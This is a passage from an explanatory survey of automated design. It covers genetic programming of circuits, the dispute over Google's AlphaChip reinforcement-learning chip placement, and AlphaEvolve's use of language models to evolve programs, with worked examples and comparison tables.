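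A low-pass filter makes a good example. It should let slow signals through and block fast ones, so suppose the target is 1 volt at the output up to 1,000 Hz and 0 volts from 2,000 Hz upwards. The seed is a 2-volt source with a resistance R of 1,000 ohms, joined by a wire to a load of 1,000 ohms. Half the voltage reaches the load, whatever the frequency f. If a program replaces the wire with an inductor of size L, a component that opposes rapid changes in current, the output becomes

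V = 2R / √(4R² + (2πfL)²).

Suppose L is 0.318 henries. If the program also connects a capacitor of 159 nanofarads to ground at each end of the inductor, the capacitors divert fast signals away from the load, and the output is

V = 1 / √(1 + (f/1,000)⁶).

The table gives the output in volts at four frequencies, and the total distance from the target.

| Circuit | 500 Hz | 1,000 Hz | 2,000 Hz | 10,000 Hz | Total error |
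|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wire only | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.00 |
| Inductor | 0.894 | 0.707 | 0.447 | 0.100 | 0.95 |
| Inductor and two capacitors | 0.992 | 0.707 | 0.124 | 0.001 | 0.43 |

The error falls at each stage, so selection can favour a half-finished filter over a bare wire. Adding more inductors and capacitors, arranged like the rungs of a ladder, makes the cut-off steeper. Koza's group took measurements at about a hundred frequencies and set much stricter limits than these. One of its runs produced a longer ladder of the type that George Campbell of AT&T had patented in 1917, although nobody had given the program any information about ladders.

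### What counted as matching a human

Koza called a result "human-competitive" if it met at least one of eight criteria:

- it matches or improves on a patented invention, or would qualify for a patent today;
- it is at least as good as a result that a peer-reviewed journal accepted as new;
- it is at least as good as an entry in an archive that an international panel of experts maintains;
- it is publishable as a new scientific result, regardless of how it came about;
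- it is at least as good as the latest in a series of human solutions to a long-standing problem;
- it is at least as good as something that counted as an achievement when people first discovered it;
- it solves a problem of indisputable difficulty;
- it wins, or holds its own, in a regulated contest against people or programs they wrote.

Eurisko's tournament wins would meet the last of these. *36 Human-Competitive Results Produced by Genetic Programming* is an early tally in which 23 of the 36 results involve patents. Eleven infringe earlier patents, meaning that the evolved design falls under the patent's claims, and another ten do the same job as a patented device in a different way. Six entries concern analog circuits with patents issued after 1 January 2000. Koza, Keane and Streeter (2004), in *Routine automated synthesis of five patented analog circuits using genetic programming*,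 found targets of this kind by browsing recent patents. Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, counted at least 76 results in fields from antennas and lenses to quantum circuits.

Patents are a sensible test because an examiner with no stake in genetic programming has already decided that the invention was new and not obvious. The search also had little help, since Koza's group deliberately left out elementary knowledge of electronics and did not even discard circuits with no connection to the input. But re-creating an invention is easier than making one, because someone who has read the patent knows that a solution exists, what it should achieve and roughly which components it needs, and can write the evaluator to match. The original inventor often had to work out what was worth building. The criteria also count old achievements, so a filter from 1917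 qualifies even though any engineer in the 1990s could have looked it up.

### Did more computing power bring better inventions?

Koza argued that genetic programming would take on harder problems as computers improved, because it had always done so. His group began in the late 1980s on a single Lisp workstation, which solved textbook exercises. In the 1990s it moved to parallel machines, which re-created inventions from earlier in the twentieth century. By 2000 it was using a cluster of 1,000 Pentium II processors, more than 10,000 times as fast as the workstation, and the cluster re-created inventions patented after 2000.

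The trend is real, but it has more than one explanation. Over the same years, the group was also improving its methods and choosing more ambitious targets, and a patent from 2001 is not necessarily harder to re-create than one from 1931. By Koza's account, each step up in ambition took roughly ten times as much computing. If that pattern held, exponentially faster computers would bring new steps at a steady rate rather than an accelerating one.

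Much of the computing went to evaluating candidates. Populations in this work reached hundreds of thousands. With 300,000 candidates, 30 generations and a tenth of a second per simulation, a run would take more than ten days on one processor. Parallel machines help because they can simulate many candidates at once, but larger circuits take longer to simulate and usually need more candidates.

Evolved programs also tend to grow without getting better, a problem known as bloat. A branch that adds zero doesn't change a program's output, but it can protect a good program, because a crossover that cuts into that branch leaves the working parts intact. Such branches therefore accumulate over the generations and slow down every evaluation. Researchers limit the size of the trees or penalise large ones, which risks ruling out a solution that needs a larger tree.

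Digital circuits such as the three-bit multiplier were harder still, partly because of how they are scored. A nearly correct analog filter produces nearly correct output, and about a hundred measurements describe it well. A digital circuit with one wrong gate can give very wrong answers, while a useless one can score well. For example, the highest bit of a three-bit product is 1 in only 6 of the 64 possible cases, so a wire stuck at 0 gets that bit right 91% of the time. Selection therefore does little to favor circuits that replace the wire with the beginnings of the correct logic.

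Testing also becomes impractical as the numbers get longer. Two three-bit inputs have 64 combinations, and two eight-bit inputs have 65,536. Two 32-bit inputs have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which would take nearly 600 years to test at a billion per second. A mathematical proof can replace these tests, but a genetic algorithm can't use a failed proof to rank wrong circuits by how close they are to correct. The adder searches of the 2020s didn't have this problem because they only regrouped the carries and didn't need to discover how to add.

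## Do learning systems lay out chips better than engineers?

Chip layout avoids the scoring problem that kept genetic programming from designing large digital circuits. The circuit is correct before the search starts, every legal layout computes the same results, and a slightly better layout gets a slightly better score. Google's AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning to place a circuit's large components, and Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of AI chips. Other researchers dispute the claim that it beats skilled engineers and older software, and the two sides have never agreed on a fair test.

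### Placement as a series of moves

A chip consists of dozens of blocks, and one block can contain a few hundred macros (large ready-made components, mostly memories) and millions of standard cells (small logic gates). *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) treats macro placement as a game with one move per macro, played on a grid over the empty block. An earlier version, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020), used about 30 rows and 30 columns and placed the largest macros first, so that none would run out of room.

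For each move, a neural network gives every square a probability, and a filter rules out squares where the macro would overlap another or make the area too crowded. Once the system has placed all the macros, a simpler program places the standard cells, which the system has already grouped into a few thousand clusters. This program treats connections as springs that pull clusters together, and it pushes overlapping clusters apart. There are more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ ways to fill 1,000 squares with 1,000 clusters.

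Every move earns a reward of zero except the last, which earns

R = −W − λC − γD.

W is an estimate of the total wirelength, C of the congestion (how heavily the wires load the space available for them) and D of the density of components. People set the weights λ and γ, which were both 0.01 in the *Nature* paper. To estimate the length of one connection, the program adds the width and height of the smallest rectangle that contains all the points the connection joins. For points at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 6), the rectangle is 3 wide and 5 high, so the estimated length is 8.

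This reward is a proxy for the power, performance and area of the finished layout, which are what engineers care about. Commercial tools can take up to 72 hours to measure those, which is too slow for reinforcement learning because it needs hundreds of thousands of scored examples.

The system also needs a description of the circuit that it can learn from. A circuit is a graph, with components as nodes and connections as edges, so Mirhoseini and colleagues used a graph neural network. The network gives each component a list of numbers that initially describes its type, size, position and connections. It then repeatedly computes a new list for each edge from the lists of the two components at its ends, and a new list for each component from the average of its edges' lists. After several rounds, a component's list also reflects parts of the circuit several connections away. The group first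 trained this network to predict the scores of 10,000 layouts, and then built it into the system that chooses the moves.

AlphaChip can apply what it learned on earlier circuits to new ones, whereas older placement programs start afresh each time. For the main test, the group trained it on 20 other blocks for 48 hours, a stage called pre-training, and then on each target block for up to six hours. Layouts improved as the number of pre-training blocks rose from two to five to 20. On Ariane, an open-source processor, the pre-trained system settled on a good layout more than 30 hours sooner than one trained from scratch.

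### The comparison with Google's engineers

Mirhoseini and colleagues claimed that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable" to those of human experts on all key metrics, and that the experts needed months. They tested it on five blocks from the tensor processing unit (TPU), Google's AI chip, against Google's chip designers and RePlAce, an academic program that spreads components out as if they were electric charges repelling one another. A commercial tool then placed the standard cells and measured the results. Each table entry lists the figures for RePlAce, the engineers and AlphaChip, in that order, and lower is always better.

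| Block | Worst timing miss (ps) | Total timing miss (ns) | Area (mm²) | Power (W) | Wirelength (m) | Horizontal congestion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 374 / 136 / 84 | 233.7 / 47.6 / 23.3 | 1.693 / 1.681 / 1.682 | 3.70 / 3.74 / 3.59 | 52.1 / 51.1 / 51.3 | 1.82 / 0.13 / 0.34 |
| 2 | 97 / 75 / 59 | 6.6 / 98.1 / 170 | 0.786 / 0.830 / 0.695 | 3.52 / 3.56 / 3.13 | 61.1 / 62.9 / 59.1 | 1.58 / 0.23 / 0.45 |
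| 3 | 193 / 18 / 11 | 3.9 / 0.2 / 2.2 | 0.867 / 0.870 / 0.868 | 1.36 / 1.42 / 1.38 | 18.8 / 20.7 / 20.8 | 0.19 / 0.22 / 0.04 |
| 4 | 58 / 58 / 52 | 11.2 / 17.9 / 0.7 | 0.944 / 0.948 / 0.943 | 2.21 / 2.17 / 2.21 | 27.4 / 29.2 / 28.5 | 0.03 / 0.00 / 0.03 |
| 5 | 156 / 107 / 68 | 254.6 / 97.2 / 141.0 | 1.477 / 1.481 / 1.472 | 3.24 / 3.23 / 3.28 | 31.8 / 38.0 / 36.6 | 0.04 / 0.00 / 0.01 |

These figures support "comparable" better than "superior". AlphaChip's slowest signal was less late than the engineers' on all five blocks, but its total lateness was greater on three of them. Its layouts used less power than the engineers' on three blocks and more on two. Across all five, they used 3.8% less power and 2.8% less wire. RePlAce used the least wire overall, but the group judged three of its layouts unusable because they exceeded the limits on timing or congestion.

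The paper's main critic was Igor Markov, a former professor at the University of Michigan. In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), he objected that the six-hour figure left out pre-training and covered only the macros, and that the original paper did not describe the engineers' qualifications or how much effort they made. Five blocks are also a small sample.

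Google's best evidence is a study it has described but not published in full. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that Google compared methods on 20 TPU blocks in May 2020. The engineer responsible for each block ranked unlabelled layouts by their final measurements, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip came first most often, followed by human experts and then commercial software. It beat one leading commercial tool by 13 blocks to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with ties on the rest. Hiding the source of each layout was good practice, but the blocks were Google's own and outsiders cannot check the measurements.

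### Simulated annealing as a rival

In macro placement, simulated annealing makes random changes to the layout, such as swapping two macros. The program normally accepts a change that worsens the layout's score by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T falls during the run. If a change worsens the score by 1, the program has a 37% chance of accepting it when T is 1, but only about a 0.005% chance when T is 0.1. Annealing needs no training, so a learning system ought to produce better layouts to justify its training.

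In Google's 2020 test, AlphaChip produced better layouts than simulated annealing, and in less time. Mirhoseini and colleagues ran annealing 128 times on each of five TPU blocks with different settings and kept the best result. Annealing took 18 hours, while AlphaChip took six. The annealing layouts had on average 14.4% more wirelength and 24.1% more congestion than AlphaChip's.

Another group at Google, working with Markov and other outside researchers, then gave annealing two extra kinds of move and a better starting arrangement. Markov reports that this version beat AlphaChip with the same amount of computing. Google declined to publish the study. Goldie and colleagues say that an internal committee found the study's conclusions unsupported, and that they gave the committee short scripts with which AlphaChip beat the improved annealer. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because both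 groups used Google's private code and some of the designs were also private.

### Tests on public designs

Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, ran the most thorough outside test, reported in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023). The group used the code that Google had released in 2022. Two parts of that code, including the calculation of the proxy score, could be run but not read, so the group reconstructed them. It also wrote its own annealing program.

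The group tested three open-source designs, each in a 45-nanometre and a 12-nanometre manufacturing process. Annealing reached a better proxy score in four of the six cases and used less wire in five, while AlphaChip had less total lateness in four. Annealing also had the better proxy score on each of 17 older academic designs. The table shows the wirelength and power of the finished 45-nanometre layouts, including those from Cadence's commercial placer and Nvidia's AutoDMP.

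| Method | Ariane | BlackParrot | MemPool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, no pre-training | 4.89 m, 829 mW | 36.8 m, 4,627 mW | 123.3 m, 2,761 mW |
| Simulated annealing | 4.01 m, 832 mW | 30.9 m, 4,524 mW | 125.7 m, 2,806 mW |
| Human experts | 4.68 m, 832 mW | 25.9 m, 4,470 mW | 107.6 m, 2,640 mW |
| Cadence's placer | 4.06 m, 852 mW | 23.1 m, 4,429 mW | 102.9 m, 2,587 mW |
| AutoDMP | 3.76 m, 822 mW | 23.4 m, 4,439 mW | 111.0 m, 2,659 mW |

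AlphaChip did respectably on Ariane, the easiest design, and had the best timing there. The engineers clearly beat it on the two larger designs. Annealing's results were also mixed, because its MemPool layout had about 45,000 violations of manufacturing rules, compared with AlphaChip's 5,000.

AlphaChip was also slow. In Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar*, Markov used the San Diego group's data to report that macro placement took 32.31 hours with AlphaChip, 12.5 hours with annealing and three minutes with Cadence's tool. Patrick Madden of Binghamton University averaged results from 18 designs and found that AlphaChip needed 35% more wire than RePlAce, while annealing needed 17% more.

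Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego group had tested a weakened version of their method. It had no pre-training, used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, and had 8 graphics processors instead of 16. They also said the group had stopped training too early and tested the method on designs for outdated manufacturing technology. They compared testing it without pre-training to judging AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing system, by a version that had not been trained on any games.

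The objection about pre-training is serious, since learning from earlier chips is AlphaChip's main selling point. But the group could not have repeated Google's pre-training, because Google had not released the 20 blocks. Google also stated in its instructions that training from scratch on Ariane gave results at least as good as the published ones.

The San Diego group later repeated its tests to answer these complaints. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, since revised with material up to November 2025) describes the new tests, which started from the pre-trained model that Google released in August 2024. The group used 256 collecting processes, trained for twice as long as Google suggested and added 7-nanometre designs, including Google's version of Ariane. It kept to 8 graphics processors because Google's researchers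 had recommended that number. Annealing and human experts still did better, with far less computing. The group had also improved its annealer, which now reached proxy scores up to 26% better than before with a quarter of the resources.

This answers most of the 2024 objections. It doesn't test the newest form of AlphaChip, which can use a modern placer called DREAMPlace for the standard cells, because the group wanted to check the original claims. It also doesn't test AlphaChip after pre-training on earlier versions of the same circuit, which may be where it works best. Markov points to a later Google study in which such pre-training saved time and slightly improved quality, while pre-training on varied TPU blocks only saved time. Google has these earlier versions because its engineers revise a block many times, so AlphaChip could be more useful inside Google than any outside test has found.

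### The undisclosed starting positions

Before AlphaChip places anything, other software groups the standard cells into clusters. Google's software used a rough layout from a commercial tool to do this, a step that the *Nature* paper did not mention. Critics suspected that AlphaChip was starting from the commercial tool's solution.

To test this, Cheng and colleagues replaced the rough layout of Ariane with three useless ones that each put every component at a single point. AlphaChip's result had 7% to 10% less wire with the rough layout than with the useless ones.

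Goldie and colleagues answered that AlphaChip never sees the rough starting layout, which is used only to help keep the clusters similar in size. They argued that placing everything at one point produces absurd clusters and so proves little. In their own test on a TPU block, they used a different setting to balance the clusters without a starting layout. Wirelength was 5,133, compared with 5,176 when they used one, and timing was slightly worse.

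Each side tested only one design, and Google's was sparsely filled, which may have made it easy to lay out. Still, Google's experiment addresses the question more directly, because it removes the starting layout without damaging the clusters. The paper should have described the step, but it probably doesn't explain AlphaChip's results.

### How well the proxy score predicts a good chip

AlphaChip's proxy score does not include timing. Cheng and colleagues took 15 good AlphaChip layouts of Ariane and compared their ranking by this score with their rankings by final measurements. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.257 for wirelength and 0.048 for power. If there are no ties, the score ordered 63% of pairs correctly for wirelength and 52% for power, compared with 50% for guessing.

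Goldie and colleagues replied that the test covered one design in an old process and left out all layouts with a proxy cost above 0.9, including most of those in the San Diego group's own results. They added that Nvidia's researchers had found that similar scores did track final results. Leaving out bad layouts does tend to lower a correlation, and the score may work well for steering a search away from them. But a contest with experts is between good layouts, and the score seems to give little guidance in choosing among those.

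Timing also varies a lot from run to run. Over 18 AlphaChip runs on Ariane, total lateness averaged 65 nanoseconds with a standard deviation of 37. The *Nature* paper gives a single figure for each block, so some of its timing differences could be luck.

### The interests on each side, and what *Nature* did

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean were defending their own paper and a system that Google uses in its products. Markov had helped write the unpublished Google study that he later cited as a separate evaluation. According to Goldie and colleagues, he disclosed neither this nor his senior position at Synopsys, which sells competing software. Kahng is the senior author of RePlAce, one of the programs that Goldie and colleagues claimed AlphaChip beat. He had also reviewed the paper for *Nature* and, as Communications of the ACM (2023) reported, had written an admiring commentary to accompany it,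 so it is hard to dismiss him as someone who opposed the work from the start. He later retracted the commentary.

Satrajit Chatterjee, a Google researcher who had challenged the results, lost his job in 2022 and sued for wrongful termination, alleging that flaws in the research had biased the comparison towards reinforcement learning. Markov repeats allegations of fraud in his article. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct and cite a court declaration, according to which Chatterjee told a Google investigator that he had no evidence of fraud.

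In September 2023, *Nature* warned readers that critics had questioned the paper's performance claims and began a second round of peer review. A year later it removed the warning and published an addendum by the authors. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor who told them that "there is little that actually needs correcting". Markov says the addendum answered none of the major concerns. *Nature* let the paper stand, but the comparison on shared designs is still missing.

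### The position in 2026

Google says it sent 10 AlphaChip layouts to manufacture in TPU v5e, 15 in v5p and 25 in Trillium, the sixth generation, and adopted 7 in its Axion processor. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024) also reports that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own products. Markov suggests that Google may have used inferior layouts on unimportant blocks to try out its own technology. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd for a project worth billions of dollars, and say that the TPU team took a long time to trust the method. The growing number of layouts is good evidence that AlphaChip is useful to Google's engineers, but it can't show that another program would have done worse on the same blocks.

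AlphaChip lost in the San Diego group's independent comparison on public designs. Google hasn't accepted that comparison, and it provided no results of its own on public benchmarks when Communications of the ACM asked for them. Goldie and colleagues complained that the San Diego group had not shared the exact circuits behind its 2023 results despite more than ten requests. The group says its data and scripts are now public. There still seems to be no test that both sides regard as fair.

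Other learned placers have appeared since, mostly tested on old contest circuits. *PhysEDA* (2026) improves ChiPFormer, a placer that learns from recorded layouts, by changing how its neural network weighs distant components. The change reduced estimated wirelength by 8% to 12% on a circuit from a 2005 contest, but the comparison was with other versions of ChiPFormer. *See it to Place it* (2026) adds guidance from an AI model that interprets images of a layout. Its evaluation fixes the macros in place before DREAMPlace adds the standard cells, because DREAMPlace otherwise moves the macros so much that the learned placer's contribution is hard to judge.

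Some newer work also supports some of the critics' points. Markov had argued that placing macros one at a time was a handicap, because annealing can go back and move any of them. *RollPlace* (2026) accepts that a fixed order can make layouts worse, so it starts with a quick layout, which can come from a learned placer, and then makes randomised local changes. *EGGPlacer* (2026) uses a generative model, but it also surveys recent programs that use annealing or the kind of mathematical optimisation behind RePlAce. Researchers in China compared seven methods in 2024 and, according to Markov's summary, the machine-learning placers did worse on final chip measurements than RePlAce, DREAMPlace and AutoDMP.

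Commercial software is harder to judge. Synopsys's DSO.ai searches over the settings of the company's design tools, rather than placing macros one by one. An article on Amazon's cloud-computing site, which Goldie and colleagues list among the work that AlphaChip inspired, says DSO.ai lowers power use and gets chips to market faster. This is a sales claim, since Synopsys sells DSO.ai and Amazon rents out the computers it runs on. Standard licences forbid customers to publish comparisons of such tools, according to Goldie and colleagues. There appears to be no independent test of DSO.ai like the San Diego group's test of Cadence's placer. The approach is plausible, though, because AutoDMP, which also tunes the settings of an existing placer, did well in the San Diego test.

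### Why a better layout brings a bounded gain

A layout program takes the circuit as given, so it doesn't change the chip's memories or the work the chip does on each tick of its clock. Shorter wires save power and let signals arrive sooner, but the gates also use power and take time. Suppose the slowest signal on a chip takes 1,000 picoseconds, 700 of them in gates and 300 in wires. Halving the wire delay would let the clock run 18% faster, and eliminating it would allow only a 43% increase.

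The San Diego results suggest that the gains from better layouts can be small in practice, since power differed by only a few per cent between competent ones. On BlackParrot, the best layout had 37% less wire than AlphaChip's but used only 4.3% less power. Cheng and colleagues also took AlphaChip's layouts and randomly shuffled macros of the same size. This increased wirelength by 34% and power by 6.5% on BlackParrot, and wirelength by 16% and power by 1.5% on Ariane. A bad layout can still ruin a chip, and on MemPool the tools could not complete the shuffled layouts at all.

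Amdahl's law also limits the time saved. Cutting eight weeks of floorplanning from a two-year project would shorten it by only about 8%. A second search of the same circuit could find only improvements the first had missed, so these gains don't build on one another.

The larger ambition of Mirhoseini and colleagues was for AI-designed hardware to speed up AI itself. Their best argument is that if a good layout took hours instead of months, architects could try many more designs before choosing one, and a better architecture can improve a chip far more than a better arrangement of the same parts. But architects would still have to measure each candidate, and a full evaluation could take up to three days no matter how quickly AlphaChip produced the layout.

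## Can language models evolve better programs?

AlphaChip rearranges a circuit that people have already designed. A language model can change the design itself, as long as the design can be written as code, such as RTL or an ordinary program. Koza stored his programs as trees so that random changes would not break them, but language models can edit ordinary code directly, and enough of their edits work for a search to make progress.

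AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is the best-documented system that uses language models to evolve programs. It found a new way to multiply matrices and sped up code that Google's engineers had already tuned by hand. Most of the savings are small compared with the whole system the code is part of, and Google measured most of them itself.

### How AlphaEvolve works

The user starts with a complete program and marks which parts may change, with a comment line above and below each one. The marked code can be crude. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a one-line function that always returns the same value. The user also writes the evaluator, which can return more than one score.

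Each cycle begins with a prompt, the text that the language model receives. AlphaEvolve picks one program from its database to improve and several others as inspiration, and puts them in the prompt with their scores. The user can add equations, advice or whole research papers. AlphaEvolve randomly changes some of the wording to get more varied answers. A language model also suggests extra instructions, which evolve in a separate database.

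Two versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 then propose edits. The faster one, Flash, produces most of the candidates, and the more capable one, Pro, occasionally contributes better ideas. The models usually quote the lines to replace and give the new ones, so they don't have to rewrite the whole file. In one illustrative example, the program trains an image classifier, and the model proposes enlarging the classifier's neural network from three blocks to six and changing the method that adjusts its weights.

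Evaluators run each new program, often in stages, so a candidate that fails a quick test never reaches a slow one. Suppose the quick test takes a minute, the full test takes an hour, and one candidate in ten passes the quick test. Testing 1,000 candidates then takes about 117 hours of computing instead of 1,000. Full tests can still take a lot of computing. Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 hours per candidate feasible if many machines share the work.

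The scored program then goes into the database. If AlphaEvolve kept only the highest scorers, its candidates would soon become alike, as Thompson's did. The database therefore draws on two older methods. One, MAP-Elites, sorts programs by traits such as length and keeps the best of each kind. The other keeps several populations on separate "islands" and lets them exchange programs only occasionally.

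AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines of code in any programming language and needs only thousands of samples from its language model. Its predecessor, Google DeepMind's FunSearch, evolved a single Python function of up to 20 lines and used millions of samples.

Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of the system mattered by removing them one at a time, a procedure called ablation. They used two mathematical tasks, multiplying matrices and packing spheres around a central sphere, and averaged three runs of each version. On the matrix task, each of these changes made the results worse:

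- giving the model the original program every time, instead of its earlier successes;
- leaving background information out of the prompt;
- using only a small language model;
- switching off the evolving instructions;
- letting the search change only one function.

They tried only the first two changes on the sphere task, and both worsened the results there too. The search therefore produces better results than repeated requests to the same model. A better model also makes the search more effective, whereas FunSearch had gained nothing from larger models. None of the ablations replaced the language model with random edits, so they don't show how much better AlphaEvolve is than an ordinary genetic algorithm.

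### Multiplying matrices in 48 steps

Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices in the usual way takes eight multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 grid of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers.

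AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for such methods by gradually adjusting a set of numbers, rather than evolving this method directly. The evaluator ran each version of the program from several random starting points and scored it on the lowest number of multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. The evaluator also rounded the adjusted numbers to whole or half values so that the resulting method would be exact. The evolved program resulted from 15 successive changes.

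This is the easiest of AlphaEvolve's results for outsiders to check, because Google published the method and anyone can expand the 48 products to confirm that they give the right answer. Novikov and colleagues call it the first improvement on Strassen in 56 years, but note in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed and could not be applied recursively to larger matrices. With six levels of recursion, AlphaEvolve's method would multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices using about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's (1 − (48/49)⁶).

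The discovery is unlikely to make AI faster. AI systems mostly multiply real numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers normally takes at least three multiplications of real numbers. That would cancel the saving for matrices of any practical size.

AlphaEvolve also improved the record for 13 other matrix sizes, and the group tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Some of the improvements were tiny. In 11 dimensions it fitted 593 spheres around a central one, one more than the previous record, and it lowered a bound in a problem posed by Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

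Most of these experiments took only hours to set up, according to Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025). But outside mathematicians had suggested many of the problems and advised on how to present them. Other projects needed far more preparation. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scores that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

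The method doesn't seem to depend on Google's private software. According to *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same kind matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems.

### Savings in Google's own computing

Google also used AlphaEvolve on four parts of its computing systems. Outsiders can't repeat these tests, because the systems are private.

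| Target | Reported gain | How Google checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of computing resources | Measurements across its data centres after deployment |
| Kernel for training Gemini | 23% faster on average, 1% less training time | Timing on real chips, including input sizes not used in the search |
| FlashAttention kernel | 32% faster (32.5% in the announcement) | Random inputs during the search, then review by experts |
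| TPU arithmetic circuit | No figure | Verification and review by TPU designers |

The scheduling problem arises because a machine with plenty of free memory but no free processors can't take another job, so its memory goes to waste. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for choosing among the machines that have room for a job. If the job would use a share c of a machine's free processor capacity and a share m of its free memory, the machine's score is

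−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the scheduler prefers the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 GB free scores −3, because the job would use half of each. A machine with 4 processors and 64 GB free scores about −4.9, because it would be left with a lot of memory and few processors to use it.

Google tested the rule in a simulator on recent workloads that the search had not used, then introduced it in all its data centres. According to the announcement, the rule had been running for over a year. A saving of 0.7% is valuable for a company of Google's size. Engineers can also read the rule, which is one reason Google chose it over a system trained by reinforcement learning.

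AlphaEvolve evolved part of a kernel that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. A kernel is a small program that performs one heavily used operation on an accelerator chip. This kernel divides large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve evolved only the rule that picks the tile size, so it could change the kernel's speed but not its answers.

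The 1% reduction in training time shows how small this kernel's share of the work was. If a kernel takes up a share p of training time and becomes 1.23 times as fast, it saves

p × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.187p.

Setting this equal to 0.01 gives p = 0.053, so the kernel took about 5% of training time. By Amdahl's law, even cutting the kernel's time to zero would have saved only about 5%. A second 23% speedup would save about 0.8%, because the first one already reduced the kernel's share.

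Novikov and colleagues say the kernel search also saved labour by replacing several months of engineering with days of automated experiments, although the announcement gives the engineering time as weeks.

FlashAttention is a widely used way of computing attention, the operation in which a language model relates each word to the others. AlphaEvolve edited the compiler's intermediate version of the FlashAttention code, which people rarely change by hand. It also made the steps before and after the kernel 15% faster. These figures apply to one model configuration on one type of hardware, and Google did not report how much the changes reduced the model's total running time.

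The circuit result is the weakest of the four. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from the Verilog code of an arithmetic circuit, and Google included the change in a forthcoming TPU. But Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the synthesis tools found the same improvement independently, so the change probably didn't make the finished chip any better.

Google DeepMind made larger claims a year later in *AlphaEvolve* (2026). The report says that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Chief scientist Jeff Dean described one of its circuits as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the chip, but the report gives no measurements for this circuit. It also says that AlphaEvolve reduced unnecessary writes in Spanner, Google's database system, by 20%.

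Some customers reported much bigger improvements. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest AI models, and Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, sped up its models about fourfold. These gains may be larger than Gemini's 1% because Google's engineers had already heavily tuned Gemini's training. The report doesn't describe how well the customers had tuned their code beforehand.

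### Why cache policies improved by different amounts

AlphaEvolve can also work on processor designs, because architects often test an idea by writing it as code in a simulator. In *ArchAgent*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design cache replacement policies. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, and its replacement policy decides what to discard when the cache is full. The standard baseline, LRU, discards whatever has gone unused for longest. The group measured how many instructions a simulated processor completed per clock tick.

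They ran the search on SPEC 2006, a set of benchmark programs that architects have studied for years, and on recordings of programs running in Google's data centres. The table gives the results with prefetching, in which the processor fetches data before it needs it.

| | SPEC 2006 | Google programs |
|---|---|---|
| Search time | 18 days | 2 days |
| Processor | One core | Four cores |
| Number of programs | 19 | 11 |
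| Best earlier policy, compared with LRU | +7.0% (Mockingjay) | +2.9% (SHiP) |
| ArchAgent's policy, compared with LRU | +8.0% | +8.2% |
| Reported gain over the earlier policy | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Instructions per program during the search | Up to 100 million | 20 million |
| Instructions per program in the final test | 1 billion | 75 million |

The gain per day of searching was about 50 times as large on the Google programs, which fits the idea of diminishing returns. Researchers have held contests for these policies since 2010, and the best ones for SPEC already reached about 90% of the highest possible cache hit rate. Mockingjay had beaten its predecessor by only 1.2%, so a gain of 0.9% is normal for the field.

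But this isn't a clean comparison, because the search was measured against different policies. The Google programs ran 9.5% slower with Mockingjay than with LRU. Much of the 5.3% gain may come from searching on programs for which nobody had designed a public policy. The simulations were also shorter and used more cores. Luck could matter too, because another search on the Google programs took four days and improved on LRU by only 5.4%. A better test of diminishing returns would be to run the search on one set of programs for longer and longer and record each further gain.

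Gupta and colleagues estimate that ArchAgent made its SPEC gains three to five times as fast as human researchers made earlier gains. The human times are estimates from the people who developed the earlier policies. ArchAgent also started from Mockingjay's code and ran its simulations on many computers at once, so the comparison covers calendar time but not cost. For the Google programs, the claim that two days replaced months of work is based on how long a human project would probably have taken, since nobody ran one.

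People still had to check that the new policies were practical to build and find out why they worked. In the SPEC policy, most of the gain came from two mechanisms. One counts how often the processor uses each item and protects those used often, and the other admits new items more cautiously when many requests miss the cache. The group then had ArchAgent tune the policy's 13 adjustable settings separately for each program, which raised the gain over Mockingjay to 2.3%. It tuned and tested the settings on the same recordings, so the result may not carry over to other inputs.

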